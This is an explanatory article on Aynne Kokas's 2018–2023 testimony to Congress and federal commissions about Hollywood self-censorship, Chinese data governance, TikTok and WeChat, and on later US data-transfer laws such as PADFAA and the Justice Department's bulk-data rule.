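# Aynne Kokas's testimony to Congress and federal commissions on Chinese data governance

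## Where has Aynne Kokas testified, and on what subjects?

Aynne Kokas is a professor of media studies at the University of Virginia who researches media and technology relations between the United States and China. Between 2018 and 2023 she testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Senate Finance Committee, the US International Trade Commission and the Congressional-Executive Commission on China. She first testified about Hollywood, and by 2023 she was also an authority on Chinese data governance, the laws and agencies through which the Chinese state controls how companies collect, store and move data.

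Kokas is the C.K. Yen Professor at the Miller Center, the university's public affairs institute, and directs the university's East Asia Center. The biography on the Miller Center's *Aynne Kokas* page lists the four bodies she testified before but not the dates or subjects, which come from the hearing records.

### The two books

Kokas's testimony draws on two books. In *Hollywood Made in China* (University of California Press, 2017), she argues that Chinese investment and regulation have transformed the American commercial media industry, most visibly in how media conglomerates exploit their global brands. She did five years of fieldwork in China and Los Angeles for the book.

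*Trafficking Data* (Oxford University Press, 2022) turns from film studios to technology companies and argues that Silicon Valley's exploitative data practices help China build infrastructure for global control. Kokas uses "data trafficking" to mean moving users' data across borders, without their meaningful consent, to places where another government can access it. Both books and her testimony place a good part of the blame on American companies.

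### Film and foreign influence: the House, March 2018

Kokas, then an assistant professor, first testified on 21 March 2018, before the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Subcommittee on Asia and the Pacific. *U.S. Responses to China's Foreign Influence Operations* (2018), the published record of the hearing, lists two other witnesses, Peter Mattis of the Jamestown Foundation and Shanthi Kalathil of the National Endowment for Democracy. At the time, members of the House were drafting bills on foreign propaganda and on Confucius Institutes, the language and culture centres that the Chinese government funds on foreign campuses. Brad Sherman, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, whose southern California district had a large share of the entertainment industry, complained that China controlled the studios through its quota on imported films and through Chinese ownership of American cinemas.

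Kokas explained that China admitted 34 foreign films a year on revenue-sharing terms. A studio could avoid this quota, and earn a larger share of the box office, by making an official co-production with a Chinese partner, but the state-owned China Film Co-Production Corporation had to approve the project before, during and after production. Other producers guessed what regulators would accept. One television executive had spoken of making "China-compliant" series, though Kokas pointed out that these had no guarantee of a Chinese release. Film-makers had long cut finished work to suit particular countries, but in the cases Kokas described, they took Chinese standards into account while still developing a product for the whole world.

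Chinese companies could buy into the American film industry with few obstacles, and had acquired the studio Legendary Entertainment and the cinema chains AMC and Carmike. Much of Kokas's evidence came from public remarks at industry events, including Los Angeles conferences whose organisers had invited Chinese regulators to explain the content rules. These remarks are good evidence that studios wanted to comply, but they do not show how many films changed as a result.

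Kokas expected little from negotiation with Beijing, because of the political role of media in China, and so aimed her proposals at conduct inside the United States. She asked Congress to bar Chinese regulators from lobbying industry leaders at American events, and to consider a non-binding resolution urging producers to resist foreign censorship. Three further measures would apply to any country that the US Trade Representative found in breach of its World Trade Organization commitments on film and television:

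- State-backed investors from that country would have to report their spending on American media production.
- State-owned investors could not buy into American media at all.
- Media companies from that country could not list their shares in the United States.

The Trade Representative had said in January 2018 that China was not meeting those commitments, so all three could have applied to China at once.

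Kokas read out these five proposals, but her written text includes one more. That proposal would have extended reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the government panel that screens foreign takeovers for security risks, to single films and groups of films, provided the panel also got more money and expertise.

Someone who reads only the transcript of the live session at Kokas's 2021 Senate hearing will miss most of what she submitted. In the printed volume, her opening statement starts on page 6, her prepared statement on page 56 and her written answers on page 63. A prepared statement is the full text that a witness submits, and it usually contains the evidence and the complete list of proposals. Oral testimony consists of a short opening statement, often cut down from the prepared one, and live answers to members. A question for the record is a written question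 that a member sends after the hearing, which the committee prints with the witness's answer.

House members also asked Kokas about subjects far from her research, such as Chinese lending in Africa and a port in Sri Lanka. She said she was taking a "wait and see approach" to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas construction programme.

Data hardly came up in 2018. Kalathil asked in her written statement whether Chinese technology companies would follow the party's rules on data-gathering and surveillance when they expanded abroad. Kokas herself came closest to the subject when she urged the United States to take a larger part in the international bodies that govern the internet, to which China was sending staff and money.

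### Trade: the Senate Finance Committee and the International Trade Commission, 2021

Three years later the setting was trade policy. The Senate Finance Committee held its hearing, "U.S.-China Relations: Improving U.S. Competitiveness Through Trade", on 22 April 2021, largely by video link. Ron Wyden, the Democratic chairman, and Mike Crapo, the senior Republican, were preparing a bipartisan bill that the Senate would combine with other committees' work into a larger package on competition with China. The Senate Finance Committee's *U.S.-China Relations* (2022) records four witnesses:

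- Michael Wessel, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, who gave his personal views.
- Kokas, by then an associate professor and, according to the Wilson Center's *Aynne Kokas Testifies Before Congress on U.S.-China Relations*, also a Wilson China Fellow.
- Clete Willems, a trade lawyer and former White House negotiator.
- David Baer of Element Electronics, a company that assembles televisions in South Carolina and had announced 126 layoffs in 2018 because of tariffs on Chinese parts.

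The committee treated censorship as a trade issue, which explains why a media scholar was among the witnesses. When China blocks a website, an American company cannot sell its service there. Wyden said in his opening remarks that China blocked 10,000 websites and that the few American providers it let in had to censor content to gain entry. The committee's trade subcommittee had already held a hearing on censorship as a trade barrier in June 2020. Wyden introduced Kokas as someone who had written extensively on digital trade with China, including the effect of Chinese censorship and digital policy on the United States.

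Kokas opened by saying that Chinese laws endangered American technology investment in China and elsewhere, that Chinese companies with close government ties were rapidly buying American digital media and technology businesses, and that American companies were censoring themselves because of financial pressure at home and regulation in China. The remarks on acquisitions and self-censorship extended the 2018 argument about film to a wider industry, while the emphasis on Chinese law was new. Kokas also said that American national and commercial interests had diverged as the Chinese market grew, much as she had told the House about Hollywood.

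Crapo, a member of the committee, called China's technology theft and its internet firewall repulsive, but said the answer was not "to construct our own restrictions on data and information". Any witness who wanted Congress to limit data flows to China would have to overcome that objection.

Ten weeks later Kokas testified again, this time to the US International Trade Commission (USITC), an independent federal agency that investigates trade questions. In January 2021 Charles Grassley, then the Finance Committee's chairman, had asked the USITC to study how foreign censorship affects American businesses. Wyden renewed the request in April and asked for two reports, one describing the practices and one estimating their economic effects. The USITC (2021) announced a single online hearing for both investigations on 1 July. The witness lists in the USITC's *Foreign Censorship, Part 1* (2021) and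 *Foreign Censorship, Part 2* (2022) both put Kokas on the first panel, with Suzanne Nossel of the writers' organisation PEN America, Nathalie Maréchal of Ranking Digital Rights, Maria Repnikova of Georgia State University and Susan Aaronson of George Washington University.

Kokas spoke there mainly about film. According to the USITC's summary of her evidence, studios censor themselves at every stage, from developing the idea to promoting the film. Editing a finished film is very expensive, so a company that wants a Chinese release has a clear incentive to remove anything risky early. The agency also cited Kokas on the tightening of state oversight of film. It cited both her and Nossel on foreign companies' uncertainty about how China would enforce its investment rules and on the government's growing presence inside those companies.

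It is hard to say how much of this is censorship, because companies seldom explain why they change a product and, as the USITC noted, citing Kokas and Nossel, one decision may have several motives. One of the agency's own examples shows the difficulty. It reported that Tom Cruise's jacket in the *Top Gun* sequel had lost its Taiwan flag patch, but the patch was back when the film opened in 2022, according to a CNN story in the bibliography of Part 2. A film industry representative defended compliance, telling the agency that studios have to follow local law and that the alternative would be no American films in China at all.

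The USITC makes no policy recommendations in investigations of this kind. It held the hearing to gather evidence for the Finance Committee, which could decide how to use it.

### Human rights: the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, July 2023

On 11 July 2023, Kokas testified before the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), which monitors human rights and the rule of law in China, at a hearing titled "Corporate Complicity: Subsidizing the PRC's Human Rights Violations". The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act had been in force for just over a year. That law presumes that goods from Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, are made with forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Members of the CECC had led the effort to pass it, and they wanted to know how enforcement was going and how else American companies might be supporting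 abuses.

The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Corporate Complicity* (2023) records two panels. Robert Silvers, the Homeland Security official in charge of enforcement, appeared alone on the first and reported that customs officers had targeted more than 4,200 shipments worth over $1.4 billion. Kokas sat on the second with Enes Kanter Freedom, a former professional basketball player and critic of Beijing; Shi Minglei, the wife of Chinese human rights activist Cheng Yuan; and Isaac Stone Fish, a visiting fellow at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. In October 2021, the Chinese platform Tencent had suspended broadcasts of Freedom's team, the Boston Celtics, after he posted a video supporting Tibetan independence.

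The best clue to why Kokas testified is the statement by Senator Jeff Merkley, the commission's co-chair, that some American companies supply "the technology, the services, or the data" behind Chinese surveillance. He also called for more transparency about companies' data practices. *Trafficking Data* had come out nine months earlier, and its thesis fit the CECC's suspicion of American companies better than it fit the approach of senators in 2021, who had treated Chinese digital policy as a cost to American business.

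### The CECC and the USCC

The CECC is separate from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), on which Wessel served. Most of the CECC's members are legislators. In 2023 it had nine members from the House, seven from the Senate and five officials from the State, Commerce and Labor departments. The legislators can introduce a witness's idea as a bill, as happened with the law on forced labour.

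Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to report each year on the national security implications of trade with China. Its commissioners are not members of Congress and can recommend legislation but not introduce it. The Miller Center does not list the USCC among the bodies Kokas has addressed. She was also not among the seven witnesses at the USCC's 30 April 2026 hearing on China's data strategy, according to the commission's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026). Her known connection with the USCC is that she sat next to Wessel in 2021.

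### Terms

Four terms come up repeatedly in debates about data and China.

A **data broker** is a company that collects and sells personal data, usually without dealing with the people the data is about. A foreign government that can buy from a broker can get this data without hacking.

**Data adequacy** is one jurisdiction's formal finding that another protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The European Commission makes these findings for countries outside the European Union.

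**Data localization** is a legal requirement that data gathered in a country be stored there. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, imposed this requirement on operators of "critical infrastructure", a category that the USITC found narrow but vague. The Data Security Law, which China adopted three weeks before the USITC hearing, extended it to more types of data, to be defined in later regulations. Localization can also affect speech, since people may be more careful online if they think the government can lawfully read what a company stores.

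An **extraterritorial law** is one that a state applies to conduct outside its territory. Under the Hong Kong National Security Law of 2020, prosecutors can charge a person for speech that the authorities consider harmful to China, wherever the person was speaking. A Hollywood studio that cuts a scene from the worldwide version of a film to please Beijing may face no such legal threat and may only be protecting its sales.

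## How does Chinese law reach American companies and users, on Kokas's account?

Kokas argues that Chinese law reaches Americans mainly through companies that want to stay in the Chinese market. China's data rules are broad and vague, and the authorities enforce them unevenly, so a cautious company follows the strictest reading. American rules differ by industry and by state and leave large gaps. A company active in both countries therefore risks punishment in China if it disobeys Chinese rules, but often risks no punishment in the United States for obeying them. Kokas told the CECC in 2023 that by declining to regulate companies, the United States was "incentivizing them to follow Chinese laws". Her case is much stronger on what Chinese authorities can demand than on what they have obtained.

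### Gaps in American law

According to Kokas, American law relies on companies to find and limit the harm their data practices cause, which many cannot do. Congress has also legislated one sector at a time. The health privacy law HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act) covers health-care providers, insurers and the businesses that work for them. A company that sells DNA tests directly to consumers is usually none of these, so HIPAA does not protect the genetic data it holds. Kokas said the same gap exists for smart watches.

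The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. Kokas objected that the law protects only what the child discloses, that a site can collect data freely once a parent consents, and that the law does not appear to cover data about a whole household, such as what Amazon's Alexa and Google Home devices collect.

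This is somewhat overstated, because COPPA applies to voice assistants and still restricts a company after a parent consents. Six weeks before the hearing, Amazon had agreed to pay $25 million to settle federal charges that it broke the law by keeping children's Alexa recordings too long. But a rule about what children disclose is an awkward fit for a device that hears everyone in the room.

State laws add to the confusion. Kokas pointed to stronger protection for biometric data in Illinois, for financial data in New York, and for user data in California, Utah and Virginia. Companies can respond by moving to a state with weaker requirements. Lenders can also force a bankrupt company to sell its data. When the DNA-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, its customers' genetic data was among the assets for sale, though the eventual buyer was a non-profit led by the company's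 co-founder.

### What the Chinese laws require

Kokas cited six Chinese laws and sets of rules across the two hearings. All of them were still in force in 2026.

| Law | What it does | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law (2017) | Operators of critical information infrastructure must store data in China, and network operators must submit to government security checks | Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 raised fines and widened the law's application to conduct abroad |
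| Rules on online content (December 2019) | People and platforms can face civil or criminal liability over "negative" information | In force since March 2020 |
| Hong Kong National Security Law (2020) | Authorities can pursue people and companies for offences committed outside China | Hong Kong added a security ordinance of its own in March 2024 |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Each industry's regulator oversees its data, and the state can review any data activity that might affect national security | In force since September 2021, with detailed regulations since January 2025 |
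| Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Some companies must pass a government security assessment before sending personal data abroad | In force since November 2021, with looser export rules since March 2024 |
| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | Espionage now includes obtaining documents or data that bear on national security | In force since 1 July 2023 |

The content rules mattered in 2021 because American universities were teaching students in China online. Kokas warned the Senate Finance Committee that students, teachers and universities could be liable for material read or shared in class.

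The Data Security Law was still a draft at that point. By 2023, its review power had become one of Kokas's main examples. Every company operating in China is subject to review, and nobody outside the government knows exactly which data counts as relevant to national security. Regulators can use a review to press a company for data as a condition of staying in business, and the law makes the outcome final.

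Zach Nunn, a Republican member of the CECC, asked Kokas about recent raids on American firms in China. She replied that people at the American Chamber of Commerce had told her companies often cannot obey all Chinese laws at once. They are always in breach of something, and the authorities can choose when to act. Kokas said the espionage law, then ten days old, added to the vagueness. Her evidence here is second-hand and comes from a business lobby, but it explains why uneven enforcement can frighten a company more than a strict rule would.

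Some of the pressure falls on employees. Kokas said that to take a taxi or pay for something in China, a person had to give an app a passport or residence number and often a Chinese bank account, which made staff easy to monitor and punish. She asked the commission to remember this when using phrases like "corporate complicity".

Two of Kokas's descriptions of Chinese law are too broad. Her 2021 statement presented the Cybersecurity Law's storage requirement as if it covered data in general, while her 2023 statement correctly tied it to critical information infrastructure. She also cited Article 3 of the Personal Information Protection Law as proof that the law applies outside China. The article does cover companies abroad, but only when they sell to people in China or analyse those people's behaviour. It therefore doesn't cover an American app with no users in China, and it gives Beijing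 no general claim on data about Americans.

China has since relaxed its controls on data leaving the country. In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, exempted companies outside critical infrastructure from these controls if they send non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a year. Companies that send such data on between 100,000 and one million people can use a standard contract or a certificate. Those that send data on more than one million people, or sensitive data on 10,000 or more, need a full security assessment. Transfers needed for travel bookings, online purchases and staff management are also exempt. The changes helped foreign companies considerably, but did not alter the state's power to inspect data inside China, on which Kokas's argument rests.

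A witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, took a harder line before a Senate subcommittee in September 2022. The witness argued that the two laws of 2021 demand "unlimited state control over data", even when the company handling it is overseas, and let Beijing veto foreign governments' requests for data held in China (FDD, 2022). The first law on the witness's list is the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work. Neither of Kokas's prepared statements cites that law, although it is the most direct legal basis for her concern about Chinese-owned companies.

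### Would an American rule change what companies do?

China has punished companies for what they do elsewhere. Kokas's examples include Marriott, whose Chinese website the authorities shut down after the company listed Taiwan and Tibet as countries, and H&M, whose shops disappeared from Chinese map services after it spoke about Xinjiang. When no American law discourages giving in, companies lose less by doing so than by resisting.

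It is less clear that an American law would reverse the choice. Isaac Stone Fish, testifying beside Kokas in 2023, thought it would help. He said companies complain about regulation but also hide behind it, because it lets them tell Beijing that they would like to co-operate but have to obey American law. But according to the testimony published by FDD, foreign companies in China already live in "permanent limbo between Chinese and U.S. laws", able to comply with one but not the other. An American rule makes giving in to Beijing more expensive but leaves the Chinese penalty in place, so a company that earns more in China than it would lose in American fines may still give in. Kokas's reasoning therefore supports rules with heavy penalties more than it supports rules in general.

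### American companies in China, Chinese companies in America

Kokas's argument tends to blur the distinction between American companies operating in China and Chinese companies operating in the United States. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Yale Law School, treated them as separate problems in testimony on 4 March 2020, at the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Dangerous Partners* (2020).

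An American manufacturer with a plant in China risks its trade secrets and its data on Chinese staff and customers. Its American customers' data is at risk only if the company stores it in China or lets employees there open it. When a Chinese company operates in the United States, its owners and often its engineers are in China, so Chinese authorities can put pressure on the people who control the data, wherever the servers are.

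Kokas discussed American companies in China most directly in a written answer to Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked how data localization affects the theft of intellectual property. Kokas compared this to requiring TikTok to keep all its data on a server that the US government could access. Officials could then determine what risk the app posed and use its algorithm to help American companies. She worried most about businesses such as metalworking firms, which have valuable industrial processes but lack the security budgets of Silicon Valley companies. The comparison overstates the law, since localization requires storage in China but not on a government server. Storing data in China still puts it within regulators' reach.

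On American users' data, the 2023 statement relied on two Chinese-owned companies:

- The Chinese company Haier bought GE Appliances in 2016 for $5.4 billion. Its connected appliances send data to a Haier platform that, according to Kokas, uses a system run by the Chinese technology company Baidu.
- The state-owned ChemChina bought Syngenta, a Swiss seeds and pesticides company, in 2017 for $43 billion. Syngenta's farm-management software covered 10.5 million acres of American land in 2021.

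Both cases show why ownership matters, but neither shows what the incentive argument predicts, which is an American-owned company surrendering its American users' data because no American law forbade it. Kokas presented the cases as a risk that Chinese law would force companies to share data, and did not claim that it had.

### Four legal routes to a Chinese company

Chinese hackers have stolen millions of Americans' records, but Senator Wyden wanted to know about data that China could get without breaking the law. In her written answer to the Senate Finance Committee, Kokas listed four ways in which Chinese companies could lawfully acquire it in 2021:

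- A Chinese company operating in the United States collects the data itself.
- A Chinese company receives it through a partnership with an American company.
- A company of any nationality collects it in the United States and sells it to a Chinese company through a data broker agreement.
- A company that is neither Chinese nor American collects it, then sells it to a Chinese company or shares it with a Chinese partner.

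All four routes end at a Chinese company, and Chinese law matters when the state then asks that company for the data. The broker route needs no Chinese presence in the United States, so a ban on Chinese apps would leave it open. The route through third countries is the hardest to police, because most countries trade with both the United States and China. Kokas called Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa digital "swing states" for this reason.

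### Three levels of risk

Nunn, a former Air Force information warfare officer, also asked Kokas how China used artificial intelligence, blockchain and consumer apps to gather data. Kokas divided the risk into three levels.

Kokas ranked the risk to individuals lowest, because "most people are not that interesting". That is reasonable for the average user, but Beijing is very interested in some people. Wyden had asked about espionage against government officials. Kokas herself warned in her 2021 statement that China could combine commercial data with records its hackers had taken from the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that holds federal employees' files. Jennifer Wexton, another member of the CECC, told Kokas that the Communist Party was surely interested in her too and that she should lock down her devices.

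The next level is economic competition. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, could collect data in the United States, while equivalent American companies could not operate in China. Kokas called this an asymmetrical trade in data and argued that it let Chinese companies out-compete American ones. China's leaders do think data is valuable. Sacks (2023) told a House committee that an April 2020 directive named data as a fifth factor of production, after land, labour, capital and technology. The directive is evidence of Beijing's intentions, but Kokas did not give the commission an example of a Chinese company winning a market by using data gathered from Americans.

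Her third level is dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Under China's policy of civil-military fusion, the army can press companies to share what they learn, and Kokas expected this to matter for generative AI in health, communications and finance. She also said that Chinese investment in American precision medicine, which tailors treatment to a patient's genes, could one day contribute to biological weapons. This was the most serious danger she described and the one with the least evidence. She said she had not been able to research it much because she had no security clearance.

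### TikTok and WeChat

TikTok had more than 100 million American users when Kokas testified in 2021. She told senators that users suspected it of removing posts about the detention of Uyghurs and the Hong Kong protests, and cited a study from the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto.

*TikTok vs Douyin* (Lin, 2021) examined November 2019 versions of TikTok for Android and Douyin, ByteDance's separate app for China. Lin used software to collect TikTok posts with politically sensitive hashtags and check whether they were still there, but the results were inconclusive. Lin also searched both apps for phrases that WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, was known to censor. Douyin restricted some political terms, while TikTok restricted none of those tested. Neither app appeared to send contact lists or location data without permission. However, the two apps shared much of their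 code, and ByteDance's servers could switch some features on or off remotely. Lin worried that this could activate hidden features that violated privacy but could not confirm it.

Kokas accurately reported the result as inconclusive, but she placed it under a heading stating that Chinese financial interests were already causing censorship and disinformation. The study does not support so firm a claim about TikTok. Lin also reviewed other evidence. In March 2020 The Intercept had published leaked instructions for TikTok moderators to block political livestreams that harmed "national honor". TikTok replied that the rules were old and that some may never have applied.

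Ranking Digital Rights (2021) found TikTok's American privacy policies largely similar to those of rivals such as Instagram and YouTube. It found it "hard to say" whether Chinese ownership put users at greater risk. But outsiders can seldom check whether a company follows its policies. Kokas made this point about Epic Games, the Fortnite maker partly owned by Tencent. Epic said it did not share data with its Chinese partners, but she had no way to verify that.

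Better evidence on TikTok came from inside the company. In Senate testimony, Cain (2022) cited a June 2022 BuzzFeed report that people in China had repeatedly accessed American users' data. The report was based on leaked audio from 80 internal meetings. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had obtained journalists' TikTok data while trying to identify their sources. These disclosures established that staff had accessed Americans' data, in one case to track particular people, but not that the Chinese government had received any of it. All this evidence predates the 2024 law that ordered ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business.

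WeChat is the better example of Chinese censorship reaching people in the United States. In 2023 Kokas cited another Citizen Lab report, which found "pervasive political censorship" of accounts first registered in China, even after the user had moved abroad and switched to a foreign phone number. A student who joins WeChat in Shanghai and then enrols in Virginia stays under the Chinese terms of service. The company applies its Chinese rules wherever the user goes, so Chinese officials don't have to enforce a law in the United States. Kokas noted that little in American law prevents this.

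### Film and sport

Kokas made a parallel argument about speech, where the pressure comes from the prospect of losing Chinese sales. The best evidence is emails stolen from Sony, which show executives discussing or making changes to *Captain Phillips*, *RoboCop* and *Pixels* with China in mind. In sport, Chinese broadcasters dropped basketball games after Daryl Morey, the general manager of the Houston Rockets, supported the Hong Kong protests, and the games company Blizzard punished a player who did the same during a tournament. The 2023 statement got the details of another example wrong. It claimed that Marvel had made the Ancient One in *Doctor Strange* a Tibetan in the original film and a Celtic woman in the Chinese version, but the character was Tibetan in the comics and Celtic in every version of the film. If Marvel made the change because of China, the correction helps Kokas's argument,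 since audiences everywhere got the character that suited Beijing.

### Factual errors about companies

Beijing Kunlun Tech, a games company with no connection to TikTok, owned Grindr, the dating app for gay men, before the US government forced its sale in 2020. Kokas mistakenly wrote in 2021 that the owner had been ByteDance. Grindr still illustrates her broader point that a sale cannot recover data already exposed. Reuters reported in 2019, citing former employees, that Kunlun had given engineers in Beijing access to the personal information of millions of Americans, including private messages and HIV status.

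In the same statement, Kokas said that Apple moved Chinese users' iCloud data to government-run servers in 2017. Apple announced the plan that year but moved the data in February 2018. The new service was run by a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government, so "government-run" is a fair description. But the move covered accounts registered in mainland China, so it is evidence about an American company's Chinese customers, not about users in the United States.

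In her opening remarks to the Senate Finance Committee, Kokas listed TikTok among the American companies that Chinese firms had acquired. But ByteDance created TikTok itself and later merged it with Musical.ly, a Shanghai-based app it had bought in 2017.

She also told senators that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States did not deal with cases like Syngenta, because ChemChina had bought a Swiss company. But the committee's authority extends to the American operations of foreign companies, and it reviewed the purchase and cleared it in August 2016. Any failure to protect American farm data was therefore not due to a lack of jurisdiction.

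## Which of the recommendations became law or policy?

By December 2026 the United States had adopted much of what Kokas recommended on data transfers to China, but few of her recommendations on domestic privacy. In 2024 Congress barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, and the Justice Department followed with a broader rule in 2025. It is hard to credit her testimony with either, because members of Congress had usually drafted the bills before she endorsed them. The table shows what became of ten requests she made to the Senate Finance Committee in 2021 and the CECC in 2023.

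| Request | Year | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Frontier Act (research funding) | 2021 | Enacted in another form in 2022 |
| Limits on data sales to China | 2021, 2023 | Enacted in another form in 2024 and 2025 |
| Comprehensive federal privacy rules | 2021, 2023 | Stalled |
| Membership of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement | 2021 | Not pursued |
| RESTRICT Act (powers over foreign technology) | 2023 | Stalled, though Congress passed a narrower law on TikTok |
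| UPHOLD Privacy Act (health and location data) | 2023 | Stalled |
| Protecting Military Service Members' Data Act | 2023 | Stalled, but the 2024 data broker law covers its main aim |
| Common data adequacy standards with allies | 2023 | Partly met by an EU decision in July 2023 |
| Securities reporting on data storage | 2023 | Not adopted |
| Funding for Chinese area studies | 2021, 2023 | Reversed by cuts in 2025 |

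### The 2024 data broker law

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFAA) took effect on 24 June 2024. It bars data brokers from selling, licensing or otherwise providing Americans' personally identifiable sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to a company that one of them controls. The law sets no minimum quantity, so the ban covers even a single person's record.

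The law defines a broker as a company that receives something of value for passing on data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. This can include businesses that few people would call brokers. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Looks to Leverage PADFAA Enforcement* gives the example of a consumer company that adds details from outside sources to its own customer records. The law does not cover a company that sells only data it collected from its own users.

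The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces PADFAA. On 9 February 2026 it wrote to 13 data brokers, but did not name them, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia* (2026). In the letter, which it published as a template, the FTC (2026) said each company had offered products that involved people's status as members of the armed forces. It warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but added that receiving the letter did not imply illegal conduct.

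One of the bills Kokas endorsed in 2023 would have stopped data brokers from selling lists of service members to hostile countries. It never passed, but PADFAA lists military status as sensitive data, and the FTC focused on military status in its first public warnings under that law.

### The Justice Department rule

The Justice Department's rule is broader. President Biden ordered it in February 2024, and the Trump administration put it into force on 8 April 2025. The department's *Data Security* page describes the programme as "what are effectively export controls". It is similar to a bill by Senator Wyden that Kokas supported in 2021, which would have had the Commerce Department license exports of sensitive data. Congress never passed the bill, and the executive branch created its own controls under emergency powers.

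The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of official answers to common questions, compares the rule with PADFAA. The main differences are these:

| | PADFAA | Justice Department rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Data brokers | Any American person or company, with some duties for foreigners |
| Countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | The same four, plus Cuba and Venezuela |
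| Ownership that makes a buyer off limits | 20% | 50% |
| Data | A long list that includes private messages, photos and data on minors | Six categories of personal data, and data related to the US government |
| Minimum quantity | None | Depends on the type of data |
| If the person consents | A broker may send the data at that person's request | No exception |

The rule applies when data on enough Americans passes between the same two parties within twelve months. The thresholds are:

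- 100 people for genomic data.
- 1,000 people for biometric identifiers and for three other kinds of biological data, such as data on proteins.
- 1,000 devices for location data accurate to within 1,000 metres.
- 10,000 people for health or financial data.
- 100,000 people for combinations of personal identifiers.

The rule still applies to data that has been encrypted or stripped of names. It also applies to any amount of location data from listed government sites, and to any amount of sensitive data that a seller markets as being about current or recent government staff.

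Above the thresholds, an American company may not sell data to a Chinese buyer. It also may not give a Chinese company or a resident of China access to bulk genomic data. It may still hire a Chinese supplier, employ someone living in China or accept Chinese investment, but if the arrangement gives access to other bulk data, the company must meet federal security requirements, such as encryption and masking.

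For transfers abroad, the rule closes two of the gaps Kokas described in American health law. It counts exercise logs from a fitness app as health data, whoever holds them, and the results of a consumer DNA test as genomic data. But it generally does not restrict transactions between Americans. A company can still collect as much data as before and sell it to another American company, so the rule does not replace the privacy law Kokas wanted. It also covers only personal and government-related data, which excludes the crop data in Syngenta's farm software, one of her main examples in 2023.

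Law360's *DOJ Poised to Pounce on Data Security Violators* puts the maximum penalty for violating the federal data transfer rules at 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Justice Department did not make civil enforcement a priority before 8 July 2025 for companies trying in good faith to comply, and duties to audit and report followed in October. In May 2026 its programme page listed guidance and compliance documents but no enforcement cases, though investigations could have been under way without appearing there. Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers are trying to build private lawsuits on the rules.

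The rule is also easier to undo than PADFAA. It depends on a national emergency that President Trump declared in 2019, and a later administration could withdraw the rule without a vote in Congress.

### Resale through third countries

Kokas had warned that Chinese companies could get American data through countries that trade with both China and the United States. The Justice Department rule addresses resale by a middleman through a clause that the seller must put in its contract, but PADFAA does not expressly cover such resale.

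The section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Other prohibited data-brokerage transactions involving potential onward transfer to countries of concern* requires an American company that sells bulk data to a foreign buyer, such as a European business, to make the buyer promise not to resell it to China or the other listed countries. A seller that learns or suspects that the buyer has broken this promise has 14 days to tell the Justice Department.

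The regulation also covers online advertising. An American app that offers advertising space through a European exchange may send the exchange its users' locations, IP addresses and advertising identifiers. The regulation treats this as selling data, so the app's owner needs the same promise from the exchange.

The rule is weak because the American seller may never find out whether the buyer resold the data. A foreign company that deliberately helps someone evade the rule can be liable, but American investigators would have to discover the resale and then take action against a company overseas. The rule also does little about a Brazilian company that collects data from its own American users and sells it to a Chinese partner, because no American is selling the data. This route, the last of the four in Kokas's answer to Wyden, is still largely open.

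Neither measure stops a Chinese app from collecting data directly from people who use it. Congress dealt with that problem for one company.

### TikTok

The RESTRICT Act, which Senators Mark Warner and John Thune introduced in March 2023, would have let the Commerce Department review and block technology from hostile countries. It never reached a vote. In April 2024 Congress instead passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. That law was part of the same legislative package as the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFAA).

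The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, rejecting TikTok's argument that it violated free speech. The court found that the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China was enough to justify the law, so it did not need to rely on the fear that Beijing would manipulate what users saw. That reasoning supports Kokas's emphasis on data, but the court did not require proof that ByteDance had given American users' data to the Chinese government.

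President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing the law while negotiating a deal, which closed in January 2026. PYMNTS's *TikTok US Security Chief to Testify Before House Panel on China Concerns* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that control passed to a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, whose investors include Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment group MGX. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the limit in the law, which counts a company as foreign-controlled once owners from a hostile country hold 20%.

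Besides limiting ownership, the law forbids an operational relationship with ByteDance over the recommendation algorithm or data sharing. The parties have not published the full details of their arrangement. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party scheduled a hearing for 15 September 2026 with Will Farrell, TikTok's chief security officer in the United States. Members were expected to ask how large a role ByteDance still had.

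COPPA, an older children's privacy law, has cost TikTok more than any of the new measures on data transfers, although Kokas had criticised it for its gaps. On 21 August 2026 the Justice Department announced a settlement over claims that the company had broken the law. According to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (August 25, 2026)*, TikTok agreed to pay $300 million, and another $100 million once a court lifts an earlier order.

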